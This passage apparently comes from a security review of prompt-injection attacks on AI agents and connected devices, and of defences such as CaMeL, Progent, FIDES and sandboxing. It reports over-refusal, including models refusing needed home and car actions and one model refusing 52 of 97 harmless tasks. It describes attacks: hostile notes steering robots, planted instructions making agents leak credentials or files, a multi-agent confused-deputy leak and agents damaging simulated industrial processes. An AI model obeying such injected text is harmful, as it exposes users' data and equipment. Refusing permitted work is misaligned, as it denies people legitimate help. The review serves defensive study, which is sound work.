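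In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's reasoning mentioned the note. The models had read the text correctly but wrongly treated it as authoritative, much as Gemini did with the invitations. The study's 5,670 trials include ten repeats of every combination at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so they are less varied than 5,670 distinct trials would be. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also well behind current models.

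*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of robot teams, gave the hostile text directly to the model instead of having a camera read it from a note. A camera may misread a note, which would make an attack harder, so the study's attack success rates are an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges.

### Refusal as a failure in homes and cars

An assistant that never acts would resist every attack, so a useful test also has to include genuine requests. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out scenes in a home where speech on television, text on a screen or a conversation between people could seem like a command. In each of the 17 video clips they scored, a model had to decide whether to carry out a proposed action, such as turning off a light. Acting was the right decision in three of the clips.

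The nine arrangements of models each took a wrong action on between zero and four of the 14 clips. But eight of them carried out none of the three needed actions, and the ninth carried out only one. None of the nine raised the alarm when a person really fell. A program that always refused would have been right 82% of the time, at least as often as any of them. Three clips are too few to estimate how often such an assistant would fail, but they show why a low rate of unsafe actions isn't enough.

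*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in 202 written scenarios about voice commands in cars. Each scenario stated who was speaking, what the car was doing and which functions were available. In 161 of them, the model should not have carried out the command immediately. GPT-4o and two Gemini models each wrongly chose to do so in two or three of these, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did in 22. An even smaller Llama model given general safety advice made no such errors, but it also refused all 41 commands it should have carried out.

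Afroze and colleagues assumed that the car had transcribed the command and identified the speaker correctly. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested more of the chain by speaking 30 commands to each of four models through an open-source driving system in a sandbox. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some of the more capable models took many seconds to respond. Either failure could be dangerous in a moving car, even without an attacker.

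### From access to damage in industrial equipment

Industrial controllers are small computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as pumps. Changing a value in a controller does not necessarily cause damage, because the controller may overwrite the change or the process may not depend on that value.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *PLCBench*. They gave agents network access to four commercial controllers running simulated industrial processes, and told the agents to cause and sustain a harmful condition. The agents, built on five families of models, succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31%). In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that the process used but couldn't sustain the harm. Agents therefore succeeded in 55% of the 137 runs in which they changed such a value.

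An attack graph should include the path from controller access to physical damage, since at least one run succeeded with each combination of controller and process. But treating access as equivalent to damage would overstate the risk. Once agents had changed a relevant value, they succeeded 64% of the time when they could observe the process in more detail, compared with 44% otherwise. This suggests that defenders should restrict read-only access to process data as well as permission to change settings.

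The agents in this study worked for the attacker, who was already inside the network, so the results don't show how easily a stranger's message could make a factory's own agent act against the factory.

### What the demonstrations can establish

The studies differ greatly in how much of the system was real:

| Study | What was real | Number of tests | What was simulated or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
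| Nassi and colleagues | Gemini assistants, phones, windows, boiler and lights | 14 scenarios; attempts not given | An attacker outside the research team |
| Zhang and colleagues | Video recorded in a home | 17 clips for each arrangement | Devices responding to the decisions |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of a robot's workspace | 5,670 trials | Movement by the robot |
| Afroze and colleagues | The models | 202 scenarios for each of five models | The car and the spoken commands |
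| Feakins and colleagues | Spoken commands and driving software | 30 commands for each of four models | A car on the road |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four commercial controllers | 240 runs | The industrial processes |

Researchers have run similar tests on phone agents. *MobileProbe* (2026) attacked the agents only on virtual Android devices without real user accounts, while *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) placed hostile content in real Android apps.

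One successful demonstration proves that a path exists in a particular version of a product. It can't show how often criminals use the path, or how many homes have the same combination of devices and permissions. Feakins and colleagues present their own study as evidence that failures exist, not as an estimate of how often they occur.

Evidence on connected devices is much more limited than evidence on software tools. The SCAN-MCP team drew a random sample of servers, but none of the studies in the table drew one of connected products. Only Nassi and colleagues sent a commercial assistant a message from outside and got household devices to respond, and Google has since changed that assistant.

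### Safeguards for devices

Google chose to require the user's confirmation before an action as its safeguard for device control. In the car scenarios, GPT-4o correctly asked for confirmation in 16 of 20 cases, and each Gemini model did so in 19 of 20. The models were less reliable at leaving an action to the driver's own controls, deciding correctly in 13 to 17 of 20 cases. The safeguard also depends on the person giving the right answer, which these figures don't measure. Most of Anthropic's Claude Code testers failed to give the right answer when they saw a dangerous command. An unexpected request to open a window may be easier to judge than a line of code, but none of these studies measured that.

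Software outside the model can make confirmation compulsory. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) uses three simulated scenarios to demonstrate a laboratory agent that can use read-only tools freely but needs the user's approval to change anything. Afroze and colleagues likewise concluded that a car needs a separate layer to check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs.

Some automatic checks have measured results. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) tested RoboGuard, which compares a robot's plan with safety rules adapted to its surroundings. In simulations and real-world experiments with users who tried to make a robot misbehave, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences against hostile notes:

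| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the model to check the plan separately | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text stopped all 5,400 attacks because it removed the untrusted input, so the model did not have to reject it. Covering text would also prevent a robot from reading a medicine label. The tests did not include notes designed to evade the defences.

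Limits on the equipment work even when the model makes the wrong decision. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent connected to a real physics experiment through a filter that must authorise every call. The filter first runs the agent's script in a simulation and compares each operation with the limits set for that device. It blocks anything outside those limits and sends a person any operation that could cause irreversible damage. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the experiment, so no mistake by the model can switch it on.

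The team attacked the filter with 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests to find what it didn't protect against. The automatic check can verify only scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements made during the run. After tightening a limit, a person has to cancel earlier approvals. The filter runs under a separate account with few privileges, and the agent can communicate only with the filter. Because the account is one part of a larger design, the system's overall performance doesn't show how much protection the account adds.

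Convenience can lead developers to give agents broader permissions. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected agents to real and dummy devices through Home Assistant, an open-source home automation system. They rejected its built-in interface for language models because it excluded administrative tasks, and chose a broader one. Their main test used 250 benchmark tasks for each combination of model and method, and measured task performance, not resistance to attacks. A broader interface may help an agent repair a broken automation, but it also increases the damage that could result if someone misleads the agent.

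Physical interlocks prevent a machine from entering a dangerous state, no matter who gives the command. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a real coating machine. The machine's interlocks apply equally to the agent and to a person at the control panel, but nobody has tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. The interlocks also don't enforce every process rule. Limits on coating thickness, for example, are project policy, so an agent could exceed them and spoil a sample without triggering an interlock.

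The need for tests will grow as equipment becomes easier to connect. In August 2026 Anthropic began sharing the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate laboratory and factory devices. The *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says the company is still working with partners on safety evaluations. Under the standard, a device's description can include its safety limits. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a common driver can't work out the correct limits or guarantee that the description is complete. It calls for certified interlocks on the devices and emergency stops that work independently of the model.

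## Experiments on separating an agent's privileges

An interlock stops a dangerous command at the machine. Researchers have also tried to stop such commands inside the agent, using the kind of privilege separation that Provos and colleagues built into OpenSSH. In these designs, the part of the agent that reads untrusted text cannot control what the tools do. Many of the experiments use the same benchmark, so some of the designs can be compared directly.

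### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel service. An ordinary task might be to pay a bill stored in a file. In a security test, something the agent reads during the task contains a prompt injection, such as an instruction to send money elsewhere. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

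These results include two scores, task success and attack success rate. As with the home and car assistants, neither means much without the other. Most studies also report task success both with and without an attack.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring makes some mistakes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent booked the hotel the user had asked for and quoted its reviews, which contained a planted recommendation for another hotel. AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

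### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the agent plan its actions before it sees any untrusted text. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design with a plan to tell Bob about a meeting when Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel:

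1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address, the program asks a quarantined model, which can read the chat but has no tools. Its answer becomes a value in the program, and the privileged model never sees it.
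4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

A hostile message in the channel can't add a step, because the program already exists. In an attack graph, CaMeL removes the edge from untrusted text to the choice of tool, but the edge to the tool's arguments remains unless a policy removes it. The hostile message could still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would prevent this, but it would also block the legitimate message to Bob, whose real address comes from the same channel.

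CaMeL's policies often block harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 ordinary tasks, without any attacks. It completed 49. In 22 others, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. The policies blocked at least 17 tasks.

CaMeL's policies also examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole chain, such as "close every incident ticket you open". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a graph of states and uses a model checker to search for a path that breaks a rule, much as Sheyner and colleagues did for computer networks. This happens before any tool runs, so a bad plan causes no damage and the privileged model can try to repair it. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team had chosen the rules to go beyond what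 CaMeL can express, so the result illustrates the difference between the two systems but is little evidence of how often that difference matters.

### Labelling what the agent reads

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose each step after seeing the results of the last one, as an ordinary agent does. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. One shows whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Combined data is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

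Two rules then decide whether a tool call can go ahead. A consequential action, such as a payment, must result from trusted information, which removes the edge from untrusted text to consequential actions. A message can go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read everything in it, which removes the edge from private data to people without permission to read it.

On their own, these rules would prevent most agents from doing useful work, because once an email from a stranger enters the prompt, everything the model decides afterwards is untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can forward the text without reading it, or ask a quarantined model to summarise it into another variable. The quarantined model can also answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which a policy may accept because a single yes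 or no can't carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with a stricter agent that can pass variables along but never look inside them:

| Agent | Successful attacks, rules off | Successful attacks, rules on | Task success, rules off | Task success, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
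| Stricter agent | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The attack counts leave out cases that the team considered harmless or wrongly scored. Task success is the average for the four settings without attacks.

The rules stopped every attack even on the ordinary agent, but halved its task success. Hiding text in variables recovered 8 percentage points of the loss. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 percentage points.

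The zeros depend on how the team labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks by design. This is a fair way to test whether the rules work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own mailboxes and databases wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use.

Better models can't recover all of the lost tasks, because in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, what the agent should do depends on what it reads. For example, when a user asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, the task requires the edge that FIDES removes.

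### Checking each call against a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent. Permissions are written as rules about tool names and arguments, such as "allow Slack messages to Alice", and the check refuses any call that no rule allows. In the graph, this removes every edge from the agent to a forbidden call, whatever led the agent to attempt it. An attack that needs only permitted calls can still succeed.

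A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. If the email turns out to ask for a summary on Slack, the agent needs permission to read more mail and post a message, so the model proposes a new policy. Progent then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

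A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. An attacker who misleads the model into proposing a broader policy therefore still needs someone to approve it.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task success. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the software approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the approval requirement contributed nothing to the 1.0% rate. That rate depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. Without policy updates, the rate was 2.5%.

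When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The reviewer was presumably more careful than Anthropic's Claude Code testers, but Progent makes careful review easier because only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues also added Progent to three agent frameworks and products, LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenHands, and measured attack success rates of around 1%. Users can install Progent as a separate program between the agent and its MCP servers without changing the agent's code. In that position it can't monitor calls to built-in tools that bypass the servers, so those edges of the attack graph stay open.

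### Separating applications and remembering sources

*IsolateGPT* (2024) runs each connected application in its own isolated environment. Shi and colleagues explain that the user must confirm potentially dangerous operations, including communication between applications. This restricts the edges between applications, such as those in the chains that Zhao and colleagues built from different companies' servers. It doesn't affect edges inside an application, so if each MCP server counts as one application, all the chains that SCAN-MCP reported would remain. *IsolateGPT* reports protection against many security, privacy and safety problems without loss of functionality, but this depends partly on the user's answers.

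AGATE deals with tool chains in which each step looks legitimate, such as reading a private file and later copying part of it into a public record. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, keep two records that survive from one step to the next:

- **Authorization.** An approval counts only if it comes from the harness or the operator's settings. It applies to one session and one exact set of arguments, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A document that says "the user has approved all refunds" creates no approval.
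- **Source.** AGATE stores fingerprints of the text the agent reads, in pieces of 12 characters. When a later call would cross a protected boundary, it looks for matching pieces in the outgoing data.

AGATE makes its decisions without a language model. It removes the attack graph's edge from a forged approval to a real permission. It also removes the edge from private text to an outside destination, provided it can recognise that the text being sent is a copy of the private text.

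The evidence for how well this works is still weak. The main test used a small GLM model on 63 simulated scenarios, 12 of which targeted business tools. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent made the targeted call in two of the 12 scenarios. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record calls, the agent made the targeted call in all 12. But the model received an instruction introducing the scenario only on OpenCode, so the difference can't be attributed to AGATE. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison of the checks on a single harness to future work.

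In one of the two scenarios, the agent was only sending a message the user had requested. In the other, AGATE refused a request to delete mail, the agent rewrote the arguments, and the new version reached a simulated deletion tool. The match failed because the text was different. Translation could defeat the match in the same way, and the paper reports no tested fix.

AGATE also refused at least one step in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five were for legitimate reuse of text and two were caused by mistaken matches on file names. The team didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result, or how much AGATE slows an agent down.

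### CaMeL and Progent on the same tasks

The attack success rates in the original papers aren't directly comparable, because the models and attacks differ. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran several designs on AgentDojo under the same conditions, with 15 models that anyone can download. They included IPIGuard, which plans a graph of tool calls in advance, and DRIFT, which checks calls against a planned sequence and a list of expected arguments. They also tested their own design, CapLite. The last column gives the average number of tokens, the small units of text that models process:

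| Design | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

Each gain in security came with a loss of task success, apart from a small difference between CaMeL and CapLite. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks, but it completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent and used more than three times as many tokens.

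Much of the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL came from programs that didn't run. This happened in more than 15% of runs on eight of the 15 models, and in 68% of runs on one. Thirteen of the models were small, with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Within the Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased, so CaMeL should lose fewer tasks with a large commercial model.

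Progent had the opposite problem. Its attack success rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% on the largest. The larger models were more likely to follow a planted instruction, and the policies they wrote didn't offset this. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's own model shouldn't write the rules that restrict it. This is reasonable for small models, but Progent's much better result with GPT-4o suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

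CapLite takes its rules from the tools' definitions and the user's request. The model commits to a list of actions before reading any results, and an action can go ahead only if the user's request states its recipient, amount, object and destination. If the user asks to pay a bill whose details are in a file, CapLite therefore stops and waits for confirmation, which was counted as a failure in the test. Such requests made up only 8–12% of CapLite's failures, while in 43% the model had left a necessary action out of its plan.

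Xu and colleagues designed CapLite, so they had an interest in the result of the comparison. Its perfect score also excludes 20 tests in which the attacker's only goal was to get a sentence into the agent's answer, because CapLite doesn't restrict what the agent writes to the user. DRIFT's score also makes it look better than it is, because on each of the four models where it stopped every attack, it completed less than 10% of tasks under attack.

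### Leaks that never reach a tool

Checking an agent's outgoing actions doesn't keep private data away from the model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) demonstrated this with AgentLeak, a benchmark that also checks for private data in messages between agents and in their shared memory. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the undefended system leaked data in 94% of cases. The rate was the same with Faramesh, a defence that had stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench.

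The paper's own design, SecureClaw, adds a second barrier in front of the model. When a tool returns a private document, the model receives only a reference number and a short summary. A separate program replaces the number with the document only after checking that the policy approved that exact action. Leaks fell to 3%. A barrier on outgoing mail may satisfy an analyst who defines the harmful result as "a stranger receives the file", but it is not a cut set if the harmful result is "another agent learns what is in the file".

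### Replications with newer models

Later tests of CaMeL, the defence introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, have confirmed that it protects agents well, but mostly found a larger loss of task performance than the paper's reputation suggests. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against CaMeL with Gemini 2.5, but task success without attacks was only 38%, compared with 67% for the paper's own defence. The paper that introduced CaMeL is known for showing that strong protection need not reduce performance much, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), for example, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

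*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five models of different strengths. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These results support the view that CaMeL lowers task success less as models get better at planning and writing code, although five models are too few to establish how quickly the loss shrinks.

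They also split AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and measured attack success with 949 tests for each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so CaMeL had nothing to improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding from this table alone that the newest models don't need privilege separation, because these attacks were fixed in advance. In larger tests, attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model tested. A model that resists attacks can also be less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

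### A guarantee that fails between agents

The few attacks in the middle column succeeded even though every agent was running CaMeL correctly. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, an orchestrator wrote the summary, and a third agent sent it. The database contained a planted instruction. Neither of the first two agents acted on it, but the orchestrator included it in its request to the third. CaMeL treats whatever comes from an agent's user as trusted, and the third agent's user was the orchestrator, so the third agent emailed the data to an outsider as well as sending the summary to the colleague.

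This is the confused deputy problem again, with the boundary between two agents instead of between a user and a compiler. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that it arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass tool results to one another. In such a hierarchy, some user request will lead one agent to put the untrusted data into another's instructions. The second agent's plan then depends on that data, however well each agent protects its own plan.

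Their fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data channel. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. An attack graph for a team of agents should therefore include the edges between agents, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

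### Command lines and screens

AgentDojo's tools have narrow purposes, such as "send money" or "read file", which makes it easy to write rules about them. A command line can do all of this through one tool. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command line and tested them with five models. Neither control measurably reduced attack success. Progent also lowered task success by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the study recorded it. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, and a better adaptation might do well. But general-purpose tools made up a large share of the downloads Stein counted, so results from narrow tools may not carry over to many of the agents in use.

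Agents that operate a computer's screen pose another difficulty, because a CaMeL plan has to allow in advance for whatever windows and messages might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model produced about three times as much text as all the quarantined model's functions combined. Running CaMeL on 17 tasks, with five attempts at each, cost $5.40, or about 32 cents a task. Adding a check that the screen matched the underlying web page raised the total to $11.57.

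### What the guarantees assume

A design's guarantee that untrusted text can't choose an action holds only if someone has correctly decided which text is untrusted. Costa et al. and Xu et al. both treat tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description, like those in Huang et al.'s tests, would reach the planning model directly. CaMeL, FIDES and CapLite remove no edges on that path.

The policy can also be wrong. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a rule may be too coarse and allow the right kind of action on the wrong person's account. The harm then occurs even though the software enforces the rule perfectly.

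An agent can give a wrong answer without breaking any rule. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person, as its plan requires. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop an attacker from making the agent choose one product over other permitted ones. Gandhi and colleagues' trip planner would be just as hard to protect, because its job was to choose places from web pages.

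Most of these designs also don't restrict the user, since they treat the user's request as the source of authority. If an employee asks an agent to email the customer list to a competitor, CapLite will find the competitor's address in the request and allow the email. AGATE lets an operator set limits that the user can't change, but this helps only when the operator and the user are different people. Similarly, CaMeL trusts the model that writes the program, so if that model planned something harmful without any prompting, only CaMeL's policies could block it.

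### Whether adaptive attacks defeat separation

In tests, attackers who adapt to the defence have defeated many defences that rely on a model's judgment. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found this again in *AutoDojo*, which tested ten defences on AgentDojo. Adaptive attacks are much less of a problem when code enforces the separation. CaMeL doesn't need to recognise a hostile message, so disguising the message better doesn't help the attacker. It was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task success the most on four of the five models. Against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% against the undefended agent.

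The objection still applies wherever a model or a person makes part of the decision. DRIFT uses a model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and its attack success rate more than doubled on each of the three main models, though it stayed below 10%. Progent depends on a model to write its policies and on a person to approve the expansions. Even in CaMeL, the quarantined model can return a false value, which a policy has to catch.

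The success rate of attacks also depended on how much the user's request specified. Without a defence, the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43% of tests when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 88% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Ma and colleagues found that Progent and DRIFT often protect such tasks by allowing only read-only tools, which stops the attacker but also prevents the agent from carrying out the to-do list.

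## Evidence on sandboxing from products and tests

CaMeL, Progent and similar designs limit which calls an agent can make. A sandbox limits what a program can reach while a call runs, so it can prevent harm even if an earlier check allowed the wrong call. In an attack graph, the sandbox removes edges to files, processes and networks, whether a user, the model or an outsider would have used them.

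Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the most detailed public account of sandboxes in commercial agents, describes three designs and several ways they failed. The company chose which failures to publish, so the article can't rule out other weaknesses.

### Three designs

The chatbot at claude.ai runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container is an isolated group of processes with its own files, and this one uses gVisor, established software that separates the code from the server's operating system. The files last for one session, and no code runs on the user's computer. Anthropic was therefore mainly concerned with protecting its own servers and protecting its customers from each other. The chatbot can also have effects outside the container by calling connectors, which act on the user's accounts with other services.

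Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, because a coding agent needs the user's files and programs. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that uses isolation features of macOS and Linux. Sandboxed commands can write only inside the project's workspace and have no network access by default. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and the user can approve exceptions. This works only if the user understands the commands, which Anthropic thinks is a fair assumption about developers.

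Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge whether a command is safe, so it uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Code in the virtual machine can reach only the folders the user has shared and Claude's own settings folder, and the user's passwords stay outside. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside it could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user fix the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left code execution inside.

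Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, updates tended to break them, and some needed programs on the user's computer. Anthropic says moving the agent loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs. Moving the MCP servers matters more, because an attack path through one of them no longer crosses the virtual machine's boundary.

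| Design | What it isolates | What stays outside | Who approves exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server container (claude.ai) | Code that Claude runs, and its files for one session | Connectors to other services | Nobody during a session; Anthropic sets the boundary |
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Shell commands and the processes they start | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | The user, or software acting for the user |
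| Local virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Code that Claude runs, with access to shared folders only | The agent loop, local MCP servers, passwords | Nobody for a single command; users choose the folders, and administrators can restrict folders and local MCP servers |

### What a shell sandbox leaves out

According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the file-reading tool may still read a folder that sandboxed commands are forbidden to read, and the list of domains that commands may contact doesn't limit the web tool. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. An analyst who drew a single boundary around Claude Code would therefore remove edges from the attack graph that still exist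 in practice, as with the Codex sandbox that Bolin described.

The sandbox is also off by default, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux environment. Even when it is on, commands can read most files on the machine, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user restricts this separately. Commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that relays connections and checks each destination against a list of approved domains. The list is empty at first.

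These defaults restrict one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to communicate externally. A sandboxed command may still encounter both hostile text and private data, so protection against leaks depends almost entirely on the network limit. Each approved domain weakens that limit, as does each MCP server that can send data without going through the proxy.

### Approval fatigue and the model's own resistance

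Anthropic added the sandbox because permission prompts had stopped working well. Users approved 93% of them and had begun to tire of them within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. Users may read the remaining prompts more carefully, although Anthropic reports no measurement of this. The decisions users no longer make now depend on the sandbox's boundary, and a mistake in setting it affects all of them.

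Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic doubts that watching for trouble will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. Its auto mode caught about 83% of the overeager actions in the company's tests and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox rather than as a replacement for one.

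The model itself provides some protection, but less against repeated attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1% on one attempt to 5–6% after 100. Repetition alone could explain this rise, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time.

These rates apply to hostile text that arrives through a tool. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's login credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had no reason to treat it as an attack, and a human contractor would probably have done the same. Anthropic concluded that only the environment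 could have prevented the leak, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing data.

### A leak to an approved address

Cowork's egress allowlist, the list of addresses to which it may send data, included Anthropic's service because Cowork can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that hostile instructions in a shared file could make Claude upload other files from the same folder to the attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list, and the virtual machine's isolation remained intact.

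This leak showed Anthropic that approving a domain grants every function behind it. An attack graph that represents a domain as a single node can hide this. Anthropic's service answers questions and also stores files for any customer, but only the first function was a reason to approve its domain. A file-sharing site, a code-hosting service or a web form on an approved domain could raise the same problem.

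Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second check inside the virtual machine, which passes only requests that carry the current session's credentials. The check has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request that Cowork was supposed to make from one that an attacker's text caused. The edge remains in the attack graph because Cowork can still reach the service, but it can no longer use a stranger's account there.

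Three other flaws took effect before any boundary applied, so an attack graph that started at the first permission prompt would have missed them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported that Claude Code processed parts of a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust it. A hostile project could therefore run code before the user agreed. Anthropic now delays that processing until the user has answered.

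### Custom parts and established software

Anthropic concluded from its failures that the weakest layer tends to be the one a company builds itself. The flaws in Claude Code's startup and Cowork's proxy were both in Anthropic's own software. The company reports no failures in the virtual machine software that comes with macOS and Windows, the Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program can make, or gVisor. Its conclusion is plausible because skilled attackers have been testing those components since long before AI agents existed.

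The evidence for this claim is a handful of cases that people happened to find and report, and researchers may look first at new code because they expect mistakes there. The approved-domain leak also fits the claim poorly, because the mistake was in the policy and the remedy was another custom component. Anthropic's proxy applied its list correctly, and an established proxy with the same list would have let the same files through.

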